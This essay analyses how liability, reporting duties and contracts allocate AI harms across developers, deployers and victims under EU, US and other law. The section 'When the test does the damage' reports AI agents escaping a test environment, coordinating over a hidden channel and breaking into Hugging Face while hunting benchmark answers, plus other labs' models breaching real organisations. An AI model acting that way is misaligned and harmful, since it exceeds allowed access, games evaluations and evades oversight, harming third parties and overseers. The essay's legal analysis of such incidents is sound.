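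The AI Office may publish free, voluntary model terms for agreements with suppliers. Schnurr suggests how such terms might handle sensitive information. A developer could publish general facts about an AI model, share test results privately with customers, and show its most sensitive records to a trusted third party that confirms what the customer needs to know. Certified investigators play a similar role when payment-card data is breached. Schnurr also wants incident reports to be passed back to suppliers, which the model terms could encourage even though Article 25 does not require it.

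### Supply chains with missing contracts

Two companies can sign a written agreement only if they know about each other. Schnurr describes three supply chains in which the company selling the high-risk system may have no contract with someone whose work affects its safety.

- The software company builds its tool on another company's general-purpose assistant, which itself runs on a third company's model. It deals only with the seller of the assistant.
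- It reaches the model through a cloud intermediary. It may also have adjusted the model with data from an outside supplier, and may never have dealt with the model's developer.
- It uses an agent that hands work to several other agents, each with its own model, and calls outside web services such as search engines while it runs. The operator of a search engine may have no idea that its results are helping to rank job applicants.

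A literal reading of Article 25 could require an absurd number of agreements. A recruitment agent that relied on four models and 20 web services, for example, would need 24. Free services could still need agreements, because Article 25 exempts tools under an open-source licence, and free search engines are not usually open-source.

Schnurr would instead have companies request information through their existing contracts. The software company would ask the cloud intermediary for what it needs, and the intermediary would ask the developer. Only a supplier with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system would have obligations under Article 25, and suppliers could rule out high-risk uses in their terms unless they knew about such a use and had accepted it.

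This is much more practical than 24 agreements, but it would weaken the duty where it is most needed. A developer that sold only through cloud intermediaries might owe nothing under Article 25 to the companies that build on its model. Schnurr acknowledges that the Act largely does not specify what suppliers further up the chain owe one another, and that the result would depend on their contracts. A hiring company could end up relying on a promise between Amazon and Anthropic that it has never seen.

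CERRE, the Brussels research centre that published Schnurr's paper, states that the project received support or input from several of its members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, but that these companies bear no responsibility for the contents. Microsoft hosts other companies' models and sells assistants built on them, so it has a direct interest in how far these duties extend. The paper's description of the supply chains is still credible because anyone can check it against the cloud companies' documentation, but its proposal to limit the duty to direct contracts deserves more caution.

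### The code for general-purpose models

The Act also regulates developers directly. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must report serious incidents to the AI Office and national authorities. They must also evaluate their models and reduce the risks they find. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes how to do this. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

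Under the code, developers should keep monitoring a model after its release. Suggested methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, bounties for finding flaws, and privacy-preserving log analysis. A developer that runs its own products on the model must monitor the model in those products, but the code does not direct it to collect other companies' prompts. A developer could truthfully tell a bank that the developer has to monitor its model, but not that the code obliges the bank to accept 30 days of storage.

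Under the code, developers should tell the companies and people who use their models how to report serious incidents, and should also look for incidents in other sources, such as police and media reports. Deployers haven't signed the code, so it can't require them to use the reporting channel. To get more information than deployers volunteer, a developer still has to rely on its contract terms and its control over access.

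The code goes furthest on external testing. Before releasing a model, a signatory should normally have qualified independent evaluators test it, in addition to its own staff. It can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if a proper search found nobody suitable. After release, it should give enough independent evaluators free access, including to versions with the fewest safeguards. It also promises not to sue evaluators or close their accounts over testing done within certain limits, such as respecting users' data and the developer's policy on disclosing flaws. This promise is close to what Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024.

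The promise is less useful to ordinary deployers. A bank that depends on a model for its daily business may not count as independent, and the code doesn't require developers to choose their customers as evaluators. A deployer that finds a weakness during normal use is also in a different position from an evaluator the developer admitted to look for weaknesses.

### Laws that stand in the way

A deployer may be willing to share its records but unable to do so lawfully. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that the Act leaves EU data-protection and privacy law in force. The supermarket collected its applicants' details to fill jobs. Before it sends them to Anthropic for research into Claude's behaviour, it needs a legal basis for that second purpose, and it may send only what the purpose requires. A description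 of the error without names may well be enough. The Commission has proposed changes to data-protection law, but these were still being negotiated in August 2026.

Tests for discrimination are the most awkward case because checking whether a tool treats applicants of different ethnic origins fairly usually requires knowing those origins, and data-protection law tightly restricts the use of such data. The Omnibus now lets deployers use it where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, under the same conditions that already applied to providers of high-risk systems. One of those conditions forbids passing the data to anyone else. The supermarket could therefore run the test and tell the software company that the tool favours one group, but it could not send the records that would let the company check the result.

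Professional secrecy can be stricter still. In Germany, a lawyer or doctor who reveals a client's or patient's secret without authority commits a crime. The law lets them involve outside service providers where the service requires it, so a law firm can use cloud software. Helping a developer improve its safety tests is much harder to justify as necessary for a client's case. The firm could ask the client for consent, but the client would be taking on a risk that mostly benefits other people.

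The law protects trade secrets only while their owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. A manufacturer whose designs appear in its prompts could therefore weaken its protection by sending logs to a developer without a confidentiality agreement. Developers have trade secrets too, and Article 25 says that its rules on helping a new provider don't override trade secret protection. It doesn't say the same about its rules on written agreements with suppliers, but an introductory passage in the Act does. A developer that wants to withhold a test result will probably cite that passage.

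These barriers mostly affect raw text. An alert that gives only a category and severity, like the ones OpenAI proposed to receive, may contain no personal data or secrets, so companies that cite the law as a reason to share nothing often overstate what it prohibits. But a developer may learn almost nothing from such an alert about why an agent ignored an instruction.

### Fines, and rewards for coming forward

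A large company that breaches its duties under Articles 25 and 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, and the Omnibus extended that lower limit to somewhat larger firms.

Fines give small deployers a weaker incentive to comply than large ones. Suppose proper monitoring and reporting cost a deployer €200,000 a year. A small deployer with a turnover of €10 million faces a fine of at most €300,000, so the fine alone makes compliance worthwhile only if the chance of being caught in any year is above two in three. A supermarket chain with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined €60 million, so compliance is worthwhile if the chance is above one in 300. Liability has the same weakness in Shavell's model of judgment-proof companies. Authorities can also order a company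 to withdraw a system, which may deter a small company more than the fine does.

The Act offers some leniency, since an authority deciding on a fine must consider whether the company cooperated and whether it reported the violation itself. That is vaguer than the FAA's promise to pilots, which sets out its conditions in advance. The AI Office can also close a case if the company makes a binding commitment to fix the problem, but only for systems the Office supervises directly, mainly those whose maker also developed the model. The Office may use the information it collects in such an investigation only to apply the Act. Like the limits on the FAA's use of flight data, this restriction doesn't stop an injured person from asking a court to order the company to produce its own copy of that information.

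The reward for testing before release is clearer. A company can test a high-risk system with willing deployers in real conditions before putting it on sale, and the Omnibus extended this option to many products covered by safety laws, such as medical devices. By 2 August 2027, each EU country must also have at least one regulatory sandbox running, in which companies test systems under an authority's supervision. A provider that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith won't be fined for breaking the Act, but it remains liable for any harm to third parties, so the hospital in the earlier example would keep its claim. The protection from fines covers providers and doesn't mention the deployers that help them test, so a supermarket that joined a trial would want its own assurance.

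Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, covered both developers and deployers of systems that make important decisions about people. A deployer that discovered discrimination had to tell the state's attorney general within 90 days. It didn't have to tell the developer, but if it sent the developer a credible report, the developer had to warn the attorney general and every other deployer it knew of, which could protect those deployers' customers too.

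The Colorado law also gave companies a defence if they found a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, corrected it, and followed a recognised risk-management framework. It required no outside audit, so a company could establish the defence largely with its own records, which gave it a good reason to keep them. The defence applied only to actions by the attorney general, who alone could enforce the law, and did not protect companies from victims suing under other laws. Legislators postponed the start date in 2025 and continued to debate the law's substance, so the 2024 text is more useful as an example of how such a reward might work than as a guide to what companies in Colorado must do now.

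California took a narrower approach in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025. The act requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The largest of these developers must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use outside evaluators. As signed, the act did not require companies that only use those models to report incidents, and it did not protect developers from lawsuits in return for passing a test. Developers therefore have to report incidents that they may learn about only if a deployer chooses to tell them.

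## When the injured party never signed the contract

Reporting an incident to a government agency doesn't compensate the people harmed. Outsiders usually have to claim from a company they have no contract with. Contracts between developers and deployers don't limit that claim, but they affect which company ultimately bears the loss.

### From the accident to the final bill

In the earlier example, a thief used an accounting-software company's stolen access key to attack a hospital, which lost $20 million. The hospital first has to trace the attack to the stolen key. It can then sue the software company, the developer, the thief (who has probably vanished), or several of them at once. If it sues for negligence, it must prove its case against each company separately.

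The type of loss can also matter. Courts in many countries are reluctant to compensate strangers for lost money alone when nobody was injured and no property was damaged. In 2019 the California Supreme Court refused to let businesses recover income they lost when a gas leak drove residents out of the area. A hospital whose files the thief destroyed probably has a better case than one that only lost revenue.

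If the court finds both companies liable for the same loss, many legal systems let the hospital collect all of it from either one. The company that pays can then recover a share from the other, which is called recourse. Suppose the court assigns 60% of the fault to the software company, for ignoring signs that someone had stolen its key, and 40% to the developer, for weak safeguards. The table shows who bears the $20 million under different contracts. It assumes that the liability cap limits what either company can recover from the other to $1 million, including through recourse claims. Whether the cap covers those claims depends on its wording and on local law. Except where noted, the table also assumes that the software company can pay in full.

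| Situation | Hospital receives | Software company bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both liable, no cap or indemnity | $20 million | $12 million | $8 million |
| Cap; the hospital collects from the software company | $20 million | $19 million | $1 million |
| Cap; the hospital collects from the developer | $20 million | $1 million | $19 million |
| The software company must indemnify the developer | $20 million | $20 million | Nothing |
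| The same, but the software company has only $2 million | $20 million | $2 million | $18 million |
| Only the software company is liable, and it has $2 million | $2 million | $2 million | Nothing |

The hospital loses out only in the last case, where no company that can pay is liable. But the cap and the indemnity change how much each company could lose, and so how much it will spend on prevention.

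Suppose a safeguard costs the developer $50,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of such an attack by one percentage point. Without a cap, it saves the developer $80,000 a year on average, so the developer builds it. With a cap, if the developer expects the hospital to collect from the software company, the safeguard saves the developer only $10,000, so the developer doesn't build it. The software company would save $190,000, so a large customer might offer to pay for the safeguard, but a small customer on standard terms has no opportunity to make that offer.

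The cap does less harm when the software company is poor, because the hospital then has to collect most of its money from the developer, which bears at least $18 million regardless of the contract. This holds only if the law makes the developer liable.

Recourse also gives deployers a new reason to withhold data. Without a cap, each ten percentage points of fault assigned to the deployer cost it $2 million, and logs it shared before the attack may help the developer prove that it ignored a warning. A deployer could ask the developer to promise not to use shared safety data against it in a recourse claim. That promise would not stop the hospital from asking a court for the logs.

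Contracts can also require insurance. National Law Review recommends that customers require their AI supplier to carry cyber and professional liability insurance and to name the customer as an additional insured. That gives the software company another source of money, and the hospital benefits if the policy covers its claim. But the software company and its AI supplier can drop the requirement without asking the hospital.

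### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lets injured people claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, the directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

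| Question | Answer | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI software a product? | Yes | 4 |
| Who can claim? | Natural persons, and those who take over their claims, such as an insurer that has paid them | 5 |
| For what damage? | Death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; property, unless its use is exclusively professional; data not used for professional purposes | 6 |
| Who is liable? | The manufacturer of the product and of a defective component; for manufacturers outside the EU, also the importer and authorised representative | 8 |
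| Can the victim see the evidence? | A court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has, once the claim is plausible | 9 |
| What if the defendant refuses? | The court presumes that the product was defective, unless the defendant proves otherwise | 10 |
| What if several companies are liable? | The victim can claim the full amount from any of them | 12 |
| Can the one that pays recover from the others? | Yes, under national law | 14 |
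| Can a contract limit the victim's claim? | No | 15 |

The introductory passages make clear that software counts as a product even when customers use it through the cloud. The accounting-software company is therefore the manufacturer of its program, and Anthropic would probably be the manufacturer of a component. Anthropic can escape liability under Article 11 by proving that the defect came from the program's design or from the software company's instructions. To prove that, Anthropic needs to know how the software company built the model into its product, so it has a reason to ask for those details before anything goes wrong.

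A company that only uses someone else's finished AI tool is not on the list of liable companies unless it has substantially modified the tool and put the new version into service. Someone injured by its careless use of the tool has to sue it in negligence. A cloud intermediary that brings an American developer's model to the EU market might count as the importer. Victims could then sue the intermediary, which has plenty of money but has never seen itself as the model's maker.

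Article 15 protects only the injured person. It doesn't stop the software company and Anthropic from capping what they owe each other, so the weaker incentive in the table could remain. Under Article 12, a manufacturer has no right of recourse against a small company that supplied defective software if it agreed to waive that right. A lawyer could argue that large suppliers therefore can't obtain such a waiver, but the Directive contains no such rule and leaves most questions about recourse to national law.

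The bigger limitation is that only natural persons can claim. Suppose the attack on the hospital also shut down equipment and caused patients $3 million of injuries. The patients could claim if they could show that a defect in the software or the model caused their injuries. Under Article 13, the thief's part in the attack would not reduce what the companies owe them. The Directive would not cover the hospital's own $20 million loss, so it would apply to about 13% of the total.

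Other victims from the earlier examples would get nothing under the Directive. The building firm that lost $40,000 to a wrong payment can't claim because it is a company and its loss was purely financial. The job applicants rejected by a flawed hiring tool are natural persons, but the Directive doesn't compensate for discrimination alone. All of them may still have claims under other laws.

The evidence rules put only limited pressure on companies to keep records. Article 9 covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a deployer with zero data retention and no logs of its own may have nothing to disclose, and in that case a court can't presume a defect merely from the lack of disclosure. The presumption does apply if a product lacks logging that the law requires, but the law probably doesn't require it for the accounting assistant. If proof is excessively difficult for technical reasons,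 a court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. A company without logs would struggle to rebut that presumption, which gives careful companies some reason to keep them.

Victims can also sue long after developers have usually deleted their data. Article 16 gives victims three years from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. A developer that keeps data for the standard 30 days may delete the records before the victim has identified the product.

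Not every EU country will be ready on time. *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a law-firm commentary on the legal news site Mondaq, counted ten countries with draft laws in June 2026 and one, Hungary, that had passed its law. It also found differences between the drafts, although the Directive mostly bars countries from being stricter or more lenient than its text. A directive doesn't normally bind private companies until a country has turned it into national law, so some victims may have to rely on older rules for a while.

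Products already on the market stay under the 1985 directive, as the law firm Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) points out. The old and new rules will probably overlap for less time for AI than for cars or refrigerators, because AI developers replace their models so often.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have given victims access to evidence about high-risk systems and made causation easier to prove in fault-based claims, including those brought by companies. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026). The hospital is therefore left with whatever its national law provides.

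Italy has filled part of this gap. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that helps anyone suing over damage from an AI system. If a company broke the AI Act, the court presumes that the breach caused the damage unless the company proves otherwise. The court can also order companies outside the lawsuit to hand over logs, and such an order could apply to a developer or cloud intermediary. A company outside the lawsuit that refuses faces a penalty of only €1,500 to €10,000, which is little to a developer whose logs might expose it to millions in liability. If the hospital sues the developer as well and the developer withholds documents, the court can treat some of the hospital's allegations as admitted. Victims therefore have a reason to sue every company in the chain.

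Britain is considering a change similar to the EU's. Its Law Commission, which advises on law reform, opened a consultation in October 2026 on treating software and AI systems as products, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). The Commission expects to report in late 2027, and the government will then decide whether to legislate.

### American courts

American judges have begun to let outsiders' claims proceed against companies further up the supply chain, though the rulings so far are preliminary. Derek Mobley sued Workday, saying that employers using its hiring software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let his discrimination claims proceed in *Mobley v. Workday* on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had delegated screening applicants to it. In May 2025, she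 let the age-discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling found that Workday had discriminated.

If the agency theory succeeds, a company that sells a hiring tool will have more reason to ask employers how the tool treats applicants. The company and the employers will also have reason to worry about what the results of a bias test might reveal in court.

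The claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* reached further up the supply chain. After her teenage son's suicide, Megan Garcia sued both the maker of the Character.AI chatbot and Google, which she said had contributed to the underlying technology. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and accepted that Google could be liable as the maker of a component. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so no appeals court has reviewed that reasoning.

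The Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group, helped file the first suits over Character.AI. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports that the group and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven cases against OpenAI in November 2025, with claims that include wrongful death. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released a model despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. If they can prove this, those warnings will be evidence against the company.

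In 2025, California also passed AB 316, which stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own. The victim still has to prove the rest of the case. Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives and monitoring, may not work well on AI agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. AB 316 doesn't solve that problem, but it stops a company from leaving the victim to bear the harm simply because its AI agent was hard to control.

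### When the test does the damage

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of how well OpenAI's models could carry out cyberattacks. Monroy (2026) writes in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that the models had escaped the test environment and were looking for answers to the benchmark. According to a complaint summarised by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel and about 700 of them joined the attack.

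OpenAI controlled the test and had switched off the classifiers that normally stop dangerous cyber activity, presumably because leaving them on would have shown less about what the models could do. No deployer or user had done anything wrong.

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and for about a week it knew more about the damage. The attack took place on 11–13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. It disclosed this the next day.

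TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that the chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish complete traces of what its models had done. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing power to develop better defences. Constantin's *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July.

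In early August, Delangue said only that the two companies were having good talks. He told CNN that Hugging Face, which has about 200 employees, neither wanted a long lawsuit against a large AI developer nor had the resources for one. The Russian technology site iXBT reported the interview in *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). Neither company had announced a payment by then.

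Delangue's position suggests that models of liability may overstate the legal risk a developer faces from its victims. A company that works with AI developers every day has a lot to lose by suing one. If one in four such victims sued, a developer that expected to lose every case would expect to pay for only a quarter of the harm it caused.

On 29 September a non-profit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Hugging Face is not a party to the suit. LASST says it can sue because it had to divert staff and money to respond to the hack, which is a much weaker connection to the hack than having one's servers attacked. It wants a court order to stop OpenAI and its agents from entering other companies' systems without permission, and seeks no damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

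LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's anti-hacking law. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports LASST's argument that the agents accessed the servers "knowingly" and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this knowingly or through wilful blindness. AB 316 bars OpenAI from blaming the agents, but LASST probably still has to show what the people in charge knew.

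California's attorney general filed his own suit on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), an AFP report carried by Khaleej Times, says he accuses OpenAI of testing a dangerous product without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and counts the attack as one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

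That reply has some support. Anthropic reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure, and Anadolu Agency reported on 30 July that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The earliest of these tests took place at least three months before the public announcement, so Anthropic could hardly have found breaches that old if it had deleted its test records after 30 days.

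LASST's complaint quotes OpenAI's account of the test. Lawyers at other companies will notice this and may advise them to publish less after an accident. Staying silent would have been a poor option for OpenAI because Hugging Face had already made the attack public. A company would be more tempted to stay silent if its victims hadn't noticed anything.

These incidents also matter to deployers in limited-access programmes. If a bank let a developer's model attack the bank's own network and the model escaped into a supplier's, the supplier could sue both the bank and the developer. Developers' standard indemnities wouldn't cover the supplier's claim. A developer that wanted more deployers to join risky tests could offer to cover outsiders' claims when the test environment fails. It could also cover claims against a contractor that designs or runs the test, because a small testing firm couldn't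 pay for a large breach.

### Making companies pay, and making sure they can

Joint liability means victims don't have to work out which company was more at fault. It also protects them if one company is insolvent, as long as another is liable. Residual liability would go further. For example, the hospital in the last row of the table would receive its remaining $18 million from the developer even if the developer was not at fault.

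The usual objection to residual liability is that it raises prices, which can drive away harmless buyers, as in Hay and Spier's example. Legislators could limit this effect by applying residual liability only to the most capable models or only to severe harm, though under the first limit a victim injured by a less capable model would be no better off.

Compulsory insurance would provide money to pay claims against small deployers. How much it helps victims depends on whether they can claim on the policy. Under Italy's decree, a company must tell anyone planning to claim against it, within 30 days of being asked, whether it has liability insurance and who the insurer is. The victim can then sue the insurer directly, up to the policy's limit.

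Under this arrangement, the contract between the insurer and the deployer can still affect whether the victim is paid. The insurer can raise defences that existed before the accident, which may include an exclusion for AI. After paying the victim, it also has the right to recover the money from the deployer. If insurers used that right against deployers that had breached the policy by switching off their logs, the victim would be paid and the deployer would still have a reason to be careful. As Mondaq describes it, the decree doesn't require deployers to be insured, so it won't help the victim of an uninsured start-up.

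Anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards, and the developer may have no customer to monitor and no revenue to pay damages from. The Directive excludes free and open-source software that its maker supplies outside a commercial activity. But a company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the software's defects.

Holding the seller liable is reasonable for ordinary products, because the seller chose the model and can test it. But it doesn't help the victim of a criminal who attacks with a model he downloaded for free. Making the model's developer liable would give that victim someone to sue, but it could also end the release of models that researchers use to improve safety. The case for liability is stronger when a rich company publishes a model it knows to be dangerous than when a university publishes a small one.

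### Telling the victim

A right to compensation does little for victims who don't know that an AI model harmed them. Most of the reporting duties in the contracts and laws described so far are owed to a supplier or a government rather than to victims.

A law could require any company that learns its model has broken into someone else's system to tell the owner within a few days and to preserve the relevant logs. Preserving the logs matters as much as telling the owner, because automatic deletion could otherwise destroy the evidence before the owner has found a lawyer.

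Such a duty might discourage companies from looking for incidents. A developer that expects to owe $8 million if it finds a breach, and nothing if it doesn't, has a strong reason not to look. The duty could instead begin when the company should have known about the breach, as in the FAA's scheme for pilots, but that works only if others sometimes discover such breaches, as Hugging Face did.

Legislators could also reduce the penalty for disclosure without reducing the victim's compensation. American federal courts don't let plaintiffs use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise leave the danger in place. A similar rule could bar plaintiffs from using the notice itself to prove fault but still let them use the underlying logs. A regulator could waive its own fines for companies that notify victims promptly. It should be much more reluctant to waive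 the victims' claims, because victims would then lose compensation in exchange for the company's cooperation.

Monitoring can create a duty to warn. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. If courts hold developers responsible for every warning sign in their data, some may choose to look at less of it. A developer that sees only the category and severity of an alert has less information to help a potential victim, and perhaps less responsibility for failing to do so. But a developer that reported every violent message would send the police many false alarms and expose people who had done nothing wrong. A duty limited to specific and credible threats would be easier to defend.

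### Losses too small to sue over or too large to pay

If a faulty AI assistant corrupts the family photographs of 100,000 people and each pays €40 to recover them, the total loss is €4 million. The Directive abolishes the old €500 threshold for property claims and covers the destruction of private data, so each person can now in principle claim the €40, but hardly anyone will sue for that amount.

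In practice the owners would need to sue together. Mondaq's *Navigating the Evolving Product Liability Landscape* explains that Ireland has allowed approved organisations to bring such actions for consumers since April 2024, but generally prohibits outsiders from funding litigation. An organisation has little leverage over a developer if it can't raise the money for a case. Regulators can fine the company instead, but a fine doesn't normally restore the owners' photographs.

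In a large enough catastrophe, even a rich developer would be judgment-proof, meaning it couldn't pay for all the harm it caused. A developer worth $50 billion that caused $1 trillion of harm could pay for 5% of it, and joint liability would help only if the other liable companies were far richer. Liability therefore gives the developer too little reason to be careful. Governments faced a similar problem with nuclear power. They generally made the plant's operator liable without fault and required it to carry insurance, but many also capped its liability and left any losses above the cap to the state or the victims.

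The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer had risked a much larger one. If an accident cost $10 million but had a one in 10,000 chance of becoming a $1 trillion disaster, the expected harm from that disaster would be $100 million, and the court would add roughly that amount to the award. The developer would then pay for the risk before a disaster could leave it unable to pay.

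The proposal's weakness is that it relies on an estimated probability. The right addition was $10 million if the true chance was one in 100,000, but $1 billion if it was one in 1,000. Expert witnesses are unlikely to narrow that range by much. The proposal also makes evidence of near misses extremely expensive for the company that holds it. A deployer would hesitate to share logs with anyone if they could raise a $10 million claim to $110 million.

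Article 8 of the Directive lets EU countries set up a fund to compensate victims when the liable companies are insolvent, preferably one not financed with public money. A country could finance the fund with a levy on AI companies and charge less to those that share safety data or submit to outside tests. This would reward cooperation without requiring a victim to win a lawsuit. Even a large levy would probably raise far less than a trillion-dollar disaster would cost.

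Some plaintiffs have asked courts to act before harm occurs. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. On 12 November, non-profit groups sued five developers in California to freeze the development of advanced AI (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). They argue that the companies can't prevent catastrophes that their own executives predict. Such an order doesn't depend on anyone's ability to pay, but a judge would have to weigh the risk of a disaster that hasn't happened, using evidence that comes largely from the developers' own warnings and tests.
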